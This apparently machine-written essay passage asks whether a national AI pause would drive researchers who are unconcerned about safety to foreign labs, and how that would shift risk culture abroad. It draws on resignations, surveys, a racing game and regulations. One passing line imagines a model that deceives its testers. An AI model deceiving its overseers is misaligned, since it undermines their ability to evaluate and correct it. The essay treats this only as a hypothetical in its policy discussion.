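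How much less concerned the leavers would be depends on how much the other factors vary. Suppose that 5 percent of researchers leave, and that gains and moving costs each vary twice as much as the weight researchers place on the danger. The average leaver would then place more weight on the danger than about 25 percent of all researchers. If gains and moving costs varied five times as much, that figure would be 39 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if concern had no effect on who left. In that case, a correlation of just over 0.2 between concern and gains would make the leavers more concerned than average.

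Borjas notes in a footnote that differences in people's moving costs have little effect on his results if they are small compared with differences in income. Safety concern acts like a moving cost, so it too would have little effect on who leaves if researchers' job offers and family ties varied much more than their level of concern.

### Researchers who left labs over safety

So far, researchers concerned about safety have often been the ones who left. Dario Amodei and his co-founders quit OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese news report, says they left because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety.

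Several of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024. Jan Leike, who led its team for controlling superhuman AI with Ilya Sutskever, said in May that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic the same month. Sutskever left at about the same time and founded a lab called Safe Superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had resigned that spring because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, and he did not go to another lab.

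More researchers resigned in 2026. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, but she objected to advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought might lead the company to manipulate its users. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September.

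David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, resigned around the beginning of October. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI labs to operate more like nuclear plants. Robinson described himself as joining "a parade of former colleagues". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, points out that Robinson fears more ordinary harms and is not especially worried about human extinction. Even people who resign over safety can therefore have quite different motives.

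These cases can't show that concerned researchers leave more often than others, because people who leave for other reasons rarely announce it. A comparison would require knowing how many researchers in each group had worked at the labs and how many had left.

Anthropic's experience suggests that concern alone doesn't make people leave. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he quit after almost two years as a researcher there because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. But he also says that few people leave the company, although its staff are probably more worried about AI than those at any other large lab.

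### Why a pause could reverse the pattern

Many of these researchers resigned because they thought their lab was moving too fast or taking too little care. A pause would resolve much of that complaint. If the law had stopped Anthropic from training more capable models, Coxon would have had little reason to leave. A colleague who had been happy with the old pace would be frustrated instead, and might look for a job abroad.

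Worry about AI pushes people away from frontier development wherever it takes place. In 2026 it led researchers to resign from labs in San Francisco, and during an American pause it would make people less willing to join a lab in a country that continued development. The resignations therefore support Belrose's assumption that concern affects researchers' decisions, even though the researchers who resigned were concerned and she expected the least concerned to leave during a pause.

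Some researchers who are concerned about safety might also move abroad. After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo stopped working for AI companies, but Leike joined a competitor, and Sutskever and Anthropic's founders started their own labs. Those who went to other labs had lost faith in OpenAI but still wanted to build advanced AI. If an American pause had closed every lab at home, some people like them might have tried to start a more careful one in Britain or Singapore.

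Whether researchers left would depend a lot on what they thought of the pause. Those who feared AI and believed the pause was working would want to protect it by staying, while others who were equally afraid but thought it would only help China might see a good reason to leave. The surveys suggest that this second group could include many people, since a large share of researchers who see a serious risk of extinction still do not want AI to slow down.

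### Worried researchers who keep building

Many people who fear AI already work on making it more capable. According to Nolan, Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no competitor would be as responsible. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

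Zarkesh describes this reasoning from the inside. If employees believe that Anthropic will do more good than its competitors, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He was disturbed by how strong a case the company needed before it would risk falling behind.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) uses a simple game to show why fear doesn't always make people stop. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI, and building it lowers a player's result by 1 unit. If anyone builds it, there is a 50 percent chance that both players lose everything, a loss of 10 units each. If they survive and only one has built it, that player takes 10 units from the other. The table gives the first player's expected result.

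| First player's choice | The other player builds | The other player does not |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Do not build | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If the chance of disaster is *p* instead of 50 percent, a player whose rival is building expects −1 − 10*p* from building and −10 from not building. Building is better unless *p* is above 90 percent. Making extinction a thousand times worse would not change this threshold, because the rival may destroy the world anyway and a second builder does not add to the danger.

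During a national pause, rival labs abroad would keep building. An American lab leader who accepted the assumptions of Grace's game would want to continue abroad even if he put the risk at 50 percent. But if a second builder does add to the danger, for example by making everyone hurry, fear is once again a reason to stop. Two equally frightened people could therefore make opposite decisions because they disagree about how much another competitor adds to the danger.

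Ordinary employees would find it harder to apply this reasoning to a move abroad. An engineer at Anthropic may believe that its leaders are unusually responsible, but that gives her no reason to help DeepSeek win. She would be more tempted if Anthropic's leaders moved to a country without a pause and invited her to join them. A few researchers might also join a foreign lab to try to make it more careful.

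Safety researchers could also have a professional reason to leave. Belrose argued that a pause would harm alignment research by forcing people to test their ideas on older and weaker models. If she is right, alignment researchers who wanted to study the most capable systems would have to go where someone was still building them. Some of the most concerned researchers would then leave too, which weakens her claim about the brain drain.

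Senior people may also be more worried than their junior colleagues. Nolan quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, as writing that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Foreign labs would presumably make their best offers to senior people, so the researchers with the most to gain from leaving might also be the most concerned. But Marks was giving his personal impression, and in the 2023 survey of conference authors, seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes.

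### Visas, families and employers

Obstacles to moving could make the leavers more or less concerned than average even if nobody's fears affected their decision. In another invented example, half of 1,000 researchers are foreign citizens. Eight percent of the foreign citizens leave, compared with 2 percent of the others, because many foreign citizens lose their visas with their jobs or have family abroad. Within each group, concern about safety doesn't affect who leaves.

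If 20 percent of the foreign citizens and 40 percent of the other researchers are concerned about safety, 12 of the 50 leavers (24 percent) are concerned, compared with 30 percent of all 1,000 researchers. If those two percentages are swapped, 36 percent of the leavers are concerned. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that a lack of concern led researchers to leave in the first case and that concern led them to leave in the second, even though visas and families explained both results.

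Age could have a similar effect. Young researchers can often move more easily because they rent and have no children at school. If they are more worried than older colleagues, perhaps because they first heard about AI risk as students, the leavers could also be more worried than average. But if Marks is right that senior staff are the most concerned, the leavers would tend to be less worried, which is closer to Belrose's prediction.

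Concern also differs between employers. Mowshowitz finds a much greater sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff than at other labs, though he still thinks it inadequate. Coxon said that people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If a company with relatively unworried staff already had a large laboratory in a country without a pause, and Anthropic did not, that company could transfer hundreds of people quickly. Most of the people who left would then be unworried simply because of where they had worked.

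Remote work would remove many of these obstacles. An engineer who trained models for a foreign lab from her flat in San Francisco would need no visa and would not have to move her children. Whether researchers continued would then depend more on how concerned they were about safety. But remote work would also attract people with moderate fears who would never have emigrated, so the average remote worker might be no less concerned than the average emigrant.

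Existing data could provide a first test of whether the researchers who leave would be the least concerned about safety. The 2019 survey of conference authors asked about both safety research and plans to move, so comparing those answers would show whether people who wanted more safety research were less willing to leave. More than 1,300 lab employees also signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI, most of them by name. Tracking the careers of the named signatories and of colleagues who did not sign would show which group moved abroad more often. Neither comparison would involve an actual pause, but both would be more informative than a list of famous resignations.

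### Urging careful people to leave the field

*Devil's Advocate*, a forum post written partly in reply to a request that everyone with a conscience stop working on AI capabilities, makes a related argument about people who leave voluntarily. It warns that their leaving could make the field less careful. If few people have the necessary skills, progress will slow, and if the field has too few workers to function, progress may stop. But if enough people remain to carry on, the main effect will be to remove the field's most thoughtful people.

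The post argues that AI already has enough people to keep advancing, so it encourages conscientious researchers to join the strongest teams at companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta and act as a voice of reason there. It acknowledges that this advice depends on the companies having a reasonable chance of making AI safe. If they are certain to fail, a few more careful employees will not help.

Whether it helps when researchers concerned about safety leave a lab depends mainly on how hard they are to replace. If a lab has 100 researchers, 30 of them concerned about safety, and 20 of those 30 resign, it loses a fifth of its workforce and only 10 of the remaining 80 are concerned. If it then replaces them with 20 unconcerned researchers, it can work about as fast as before with a third as many concerned people.

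One reply to the post is that thoughtfulness does not help anyone produce aligned AI. It only makes people more willing not to build AI at all, and an employee who refused would soon lose her job. This seems too strong, since a careful employee can report a flaw, insist on another test or warn the public, though her influence lasts only while her employer tolerates it.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had worked on monitoring the company's models. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its interests, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. OpenAI said it fired them for a serious breach of trust and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The three thought their dismissal would discourage others from speaking openly.

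Careful people may also become less cautious once they work at an AI company. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing ahead as desirable. This happened even though he thinks the company selects for altruism. Its staff may have had good reasons for each step, but their presence did not keep the company as cautious as it was at first.

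The adverse selection argument is stronger against a voluntary walk-out, such as the conditional pledge proposed in May 2026, than against a pause that the government enforces. If only the conscientious resign, their less worried colleagues keep the lab running. A legal pause stops the lab's frontier work for both groups, so the less worried can continue only by breaking the law or finding work abroad.

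The argument could still apply to foreign labs. If concerned researchers all refused on principle to work for them, those labs would have to recruit people who were less concerned. They would also have fewer applicants, which might matter more if they were short of skilled people. A lab that already had a full team would lose little speed and would have nobody inside to object.

### Grace's case for slowing down

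Scott Alexander raised similar objections to slowing AI in an August 2022 essay (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). As Grace summarises them, an attempt to slow AI would mostly slow the United States, and criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless developers would reach advanced AI first. The brain drain Belrose describes would make this worse by sending those developers new staff.

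Grace replied that being first may be worth less than people assume. She built a simple model in which two competitors each divide their effort between safety and speed, and some of each one's safety work also helps the other. In one example, AI that nobody has aligned has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and one competitor puts no effort into safety. If the other puts all its effort into safety, its chance of winning falls from 50 percent to zero.

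In Grace's model, the best choice in that situation is to spend everything on safety if half of the benefit of your safety work reaches your competitor, though most people would expect racing to be better. You are certain to lose, but the winner is halfway to being fully safe, which is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe system. Grace stresses that the answer changes with the assumptions and that her models have many flaws.

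A researcher who is worried about safety could stay home during a pause and publish safety research that foreign labs might use, which could make those labs safer without her joining them. This argument for staying fails if foreign labs ignore her research, or if the pause leaves her with models too weak for useful safety work.

Grace also doubts it matters very much who builds the most advanced systems. If superhuman AI would have unacceptable goals no matter who switched it on, the intentions of the people in charge would make little difference. She suspects people overrate the benefit of having someone who shares their values do a job, although she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try".

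If she is right, an exodus of careless researchers would do less harm than Belrose fears, because careful ones might have caused the same disaster. This reply is most convincing to people who think nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe. People who think competent engineers could make them safe with enough testing have more reason to worry about who builds them.

Grace's strongest answer may be that a norm can influence people who do not share the concern behind it, because people avoid many things they see no harm in when others disapprove. If most AI researchers came to regard frontier work during a pause as shameful, an unconcerned engineer might decide not to move abroad in order to keep her friends and reputation. In the leaving rule, disapproval would increase *c* for everyone, including those whose *d* was zero.

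Disapproval would reduce the number of leavers, but it could also make them less typical. If it cut the share who left from 5 to 1 percent in the earlier example, where gains and moving costs each varied twice as much as concern, the average leaver would be more concerned about the danger than about 19 percent of all researchers, down from 25 percent. A foreign lab would receive a fifth as many people, and they would be somewhat less cautious on average.

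Any harm done by the researchers who leave also counts against a pause only if it outweighs the benefit of the time gained. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety research needs time even if AI systems do most of it. If a few dozen unconcerned researchers left for labs with too few chips to make use of their skills, the pause could still gain years for that research. If they joined a lab already near the frontier that lacked only their knowledge, the pause might gain very little.

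## How arriving researchers would change attitudes to risk in countries without a pause

If the researchers who moved abroad were mostly unconcerned about safety, they might change the risk culture of the labs they joined, meaning the shared habits and norms by which a lab decides how much danger to accept. They could do so by shifting the average opinion, taking senior posts, or supporting local colleagues who already want to move faster. The average opinion would probably hardly change, but a few senior arrivals could have a much larger effect, especially in countries with weak rules.

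### How far the average would move

In the invented example of a pause, 62 researchers left, 6 of whom were concerned about safety. Suppose all 62 join 500 researchers in another country, 100 of whom (20 percent) are concerned. The concerned share would fall to 19 percent (106 of 562). If only 25 of the locals (5 percent) were concerned, the share would instead rise to 5.5 percent (31 of 562).

More generally, if *N* local researchers include a share *c* who are concerned, and *L* arrivals include a share *a*, the local share changes by

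*L*/(*N* + *L*) × (*a* − *c*).

The share of researchers concerned about safety falls if the arrivals are less concerned than the locals and rises if they are more concerned. The size of the change is limited by the proportion of researchers who are arrivals. Here that is 11 percent, so even if none of the 62 arrivals cared about safety, the concerned share would fall only from 20 percent to about 18 percent. It would change much more at a new lab with few local staff.

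| Local researchers | Concerned before | Concerned after 62 arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 500, of whom 100 are concerned | 20% | 19% |
| 500, of whom 25 are concerned | 5% | 5.5% |
| 40 at a new lab, of whom 8 are concerned | 20% | 14% |

The country could become slightly more cautious on average, with the share of concerned researchers rising from 5 to 5.5 percent, and still reach dangerous systems sooner. It would have gained 6 concerned researchers but also 56 unconcerned ones, some of whom might know how to train frontier models.

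### What researchers in likely destinations think

Nobody has published a good measure of safety concern inside the foreign labs that would hire these researchers. The closest evidence is the 2023 AI Impacts survey (Grace et al.), which compared respondents by the region where they took their first degree.

| Median answer in 2023 | First degree in Asia | First degree in North America |
|---|---|---|
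| Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that high-level machine intelligence turns out extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| Chance that it turns out bad on balance | 10% | 15% |
| Chance that it turns out extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

The median for extinction among people educated in Europe was also 5 percent. Respondents educated in Asia were therefore more worried than the others when asked directly about extinction. But when they had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, they gave the worst one the same 5 percent as everyone else and were more hopeful about the best one. As with the rise between 2023 and 2024, a small difference in opinion could account for the gap between 5 and 10 percent.

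Respondents educated in Asia also expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents. Grace and colleagues report that regional differences in such predictions have persisted since the 2016 survey, so they are unlikely to be a one-year fluke.

These figures are based on where people studied, which is a poor guide to where they work. A Tsinghua graduate at Google in California counts as Asian, as does an engineer in Bangalore or Seoul. The results don't support the idea that Asian researchers are careless about AI, but they also don't show whether the staff of a Chinese lab are more or less worried than Americans who might join them.

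There is little evidence from China, and much of it concerns officials. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found that government officials worried about AI producing "unhealthy" or "illegal" information, while an influential minority of scholars had expressed concern about risks to human existence. Censors' concern about illegal content is very weak evidence of how an engineer in Hangzhou would react to a model that deceived its testers.

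*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) covers 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, 80 percent of whom agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Like AI researchers elsewhere, they could be optimistic and still seriously concerned. In a forum version of the survey, the students appear less supportive of a pause than American adults, 51 percent of whom supported one in an earlier poll.

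The forum version also cites a Chinese poll by the Center for Long-Term AI, in which 27.4 percent supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65 percent supported a six-month pause on all research into large models. But 90.81 percent wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance in models used for social services.

The students were not yet working in labs, and the poll was not limited to AI researchers. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), an older survey by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, collected 1,032 responses, mainly from AI students and scholars but also from people in other fields. It took place in mid-2021, before most respondents had seen a capable chatbot. A co-author of the student survey, replying to a comment on it, said the team had translated questions from Western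 surveys to allow comparison, but acknowledged that there was much less data from China.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in mid-2024. About 11 percent of those who named a country worked in Britain, and their views did not differ substantially from everyone else's on any major issue. If the views of researchers at British frontier labs are also similar to everyone else's, arrivals who were less concerned than the average American researcher would slightly lower the level of concern at those labs.

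No comparable survey seems to exist for researchers in France or the Gulf states, and public opinion is a bad substitute because it can differ widely from researchers' opinions. In the comparison by O’Donovan and colleagues, 28 percent of the British public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but only 9 percent of researchers did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows that the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 10 percentage points in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain between 2022 and 2025, but researchers' views may not have changed in the same way.

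### Senior arrivals

Average opinion gives a new graduate the same weight as the head of a lab. Suppose that five people must all approve each large training run, and that each has an independent 20 percent chance of objecting to a dangerous one. The chance that at least one would object is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. If two arrivals who would not object replace two of the five, it falls to 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. Those two appointments would hardly change the average opinion of 500 people, but they would cut the chance of an objection by more than a quarter.

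Researchers who move often get such posts, as four of the ten who returned to China in Carnegie's sample did. In 2025 ByteDance put Wu Yonghui, who had spent years at Google, in charge of its basic AI research, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. These appointments show how quickly an experienced arrival can reach a position where his own view of the danger counts, though neither is evidence that the company became less careful.

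A concerned arrival could have the opposite effect. If one of the five seats went to someone who was certain to object to a dangerous run, the lab would have to overrule her to approve one. Some arrivals would also report to people more worried than they are. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* names Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, the heads of state-backed labs in Beijing and Shanghai, among the Chinese scientists who have been most vocal about safety. They appear in the article because they were vocal, so they may well be unusual among Chinese lab leaders. A frontier engineer looking for work would be more interested in DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose managers might think differently.

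### Strengthening the people who want speed

Arrivals can affect policy even without senior posts if local researchers are closely divided. Suppose 260 of 500 local researchers want binding limits on frontier training and 240 oppose them. If the 6 concerned arrivals join the first side and the 56 unconcerned ones join the second, there are 266 in favour and 296 against. A government that consulted its researchers would now find a majority against limits, although no local researcher had changed their mind. The same 62 people would make little difference where one side already had a large majority.

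Arriving researchers' jobs may predict their views on AI risk better than their nationality does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics and engineers both averaged more than 3. The size of the gap is very uncertain because the survey probably included only about seven safety researchers, since all their averages are multiples of one-seventh. Still, a foreign lab that hired mainly capabilities engineers would presumably gain staff who are more likely than safety researchers to think these risks are overstated.

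The same experts mostly rejected the idea that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Only 17 percent agreed, and engineers were no more likely to agree than safety researchers. Arriving engineers might therefore put up with routine safety testing but still campaign against a law that limited the size of their training runs.

A small company can gain political influence quickly. Three researchers already working in Paris, at Google DeepMind and Meta, founded Mistral in 2023. Within months, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, the company opposed strict rules for general-purpose models, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become its adviser and shareholder. In November the French government joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for such models. France also had industrial reasons of its own, so Mistral was not the sole cause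 of its position, and the company did not get everything it wanted, because the final law kept duties for the most capable systems.

Mistral's chief executive attended the G7 summit in June 2026 alongside those of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The experts the council surveyed feared regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the governments that should oversee them. A country that had just attracted a famous team of American researchers would be particularly exposed to this, because it would want to keep them and they could threaten to move again.

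Researchers also disagree about issues other than safety. In the 2023 survey, 73 percent thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. People who felt strongly about this would be reluctant to work in China or the Gulf. Those who did go might be less inclined than average to object if the government asked for surveillance tools, whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

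### Whether arrivals would keep their old habits

All of this assumes that researchers keep their attitudes when they move. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI researchers, but economists and management scholars have studied similar questions about other groups.

The most relevant study of scientists, *Academic Entrepreneurs* (Bercovitz and Feldman, 2008), followed 1,780 faculty members at the Duke and Johns Hopkins medical schools, which were encouraging staff to report inventions that the university could patent. Faculty who had trained at institutions where this was normal were more likely to report inventions than those who had learned to regard it with suspicion. But faculty were also more likely to report inventions if their department head or colleagues of the same rank did. When scientists' training conflicted with the habits of their new department, they tended to follow the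 department.

An unconcerned engineer who joined a careful lab alone might therefore learn to follow its testing rules, while a worried one who joined a careless lab might stop raising objections. A whole team that moved together might keep the habits it brought, because its members would still have each other as colleagues and perhaps their old boss as head of department. The medical school study is only a rough guide, since reporting an invention carries no risk of catastrophe and the scientists stayed in the same country.

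Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found stronger evidence that people carry norms abroad in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), a study of parking tickets. Diplomats at the United Nations had immunity, so they could park illegally in New York without paying the fines. Between 1997 and 2002, diplomats from countries with more corruption left far more tickets unpaid, and Scandinavian diplomats left hardly any. Unpaid violations fell by about 98 percent after the city gained the power to take away offenders' official number plates.

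Parking is very different from AI development, and diplomats have less reason to adapt because they know they will go home. But the study's design is unusually clean because it compares people from many countries under the same rule in the same city, before and after enforcement began. The attitudes they brought from home strongly affected their behavior before enforcement and had very little effect afterward. If frontier labs are at all similar, arriving researchers who are unconcerned about risk would do the most harm where safety depends on voluntary compliance.

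### Rules and promises in the likely destinations

AI companies' restraint currently depends largely on goodwill in all four of the likeliest destinations. In May 2024, companies with labs in each of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Google (which owns the London-based DeepMind), Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. No regulator enforces the promise. A lab's own leaders choose the threshold and judge whether a model has crossed it, so a change of leadership could weaken the commitment without anyone formally abandoning it.

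The binding rules differ:

- China requires companies to assess the security of generative AI services and register their algorithms before offering them to the public. The 2023 rules do not cover research and development that stays inside the company, which is where a frontier team would do its most dangerous work. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.
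- France applies the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, developers that put general-purpose models on the European market have had extra duties if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, including testing for severe risks and reporting serious incidents. A frontier run of 10²⁶ would be well above that line.
- Britain has no law specifically about frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them before release, but developers take part voluntarily.
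- The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have published ethical principles for AI and have no known binding limits on training frontier models. G42 published its own safety framework in 2025.

A team in Paris that was unconcerned about risk would have to document its tests for a European regulator if it wanted to sell its model there, while the same team in Abu Dhabi could set most of its own rules. Gulf labs also have fewer established staff than British or Chinese ones, so newcomers would make up more of the workforce and encounter fewer existing habits. For both reasons, the argument that newcomers would change a lab's attitude to risk seems strongest in the Gulf, although a lab there might start further behind the frontier.

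These rules are not evidence of what local researchers think. An engineer in Shanghai may want more caution than Chinese law requires, and one in Paris may regard the AI Act as a nuisance.

### What the country that paused would lose

In the invented example, 300 of the 1,000 researchers in the country that paused were concerned before the pause, as were 100 of the 500 in the other country. Together they made up 27 percent of everyone building frontier AI. If the pause had stopped all 1,000 and nobody had left, only the other country's 500 researchers would still have been building it, and 20 percent of them were concerned. Adding the 62 arrivals lowers the share to 19 percent.

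Most of the fall in concern at the frontier, from 27 to 19 percent, would therefore come from the pause itself, which stops the work of many careful people. Critics of a national pause can fairly object to the whole fall, but only about one point of it would be due to emigration. The pause would also serve its purpose by reducing the number of people building from 1,500 to 562.

The researchers who stayed would be slightly more cautious as a group, but they would have less influence over how advanced AI was developed. Employees can refuse projects, report flaws or sign petitions only where they work. Once the most advanced training had moved abroad, a petition signed by a thousand researchers in San Francisco would put little pressure on a lab in Beijing or Abu Dhabi.

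The United States would keep some influence abroad. Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, have met since 2023 in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Americans might be more persuasive there if their country had paused first. The US government would also keep some control over chips. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. During a pause, it could make safety testing a condition of such sales too. That would give it real leverage over labs in the Gulf but much less over those in China, which already work under American export controls and have been developing their own chips.
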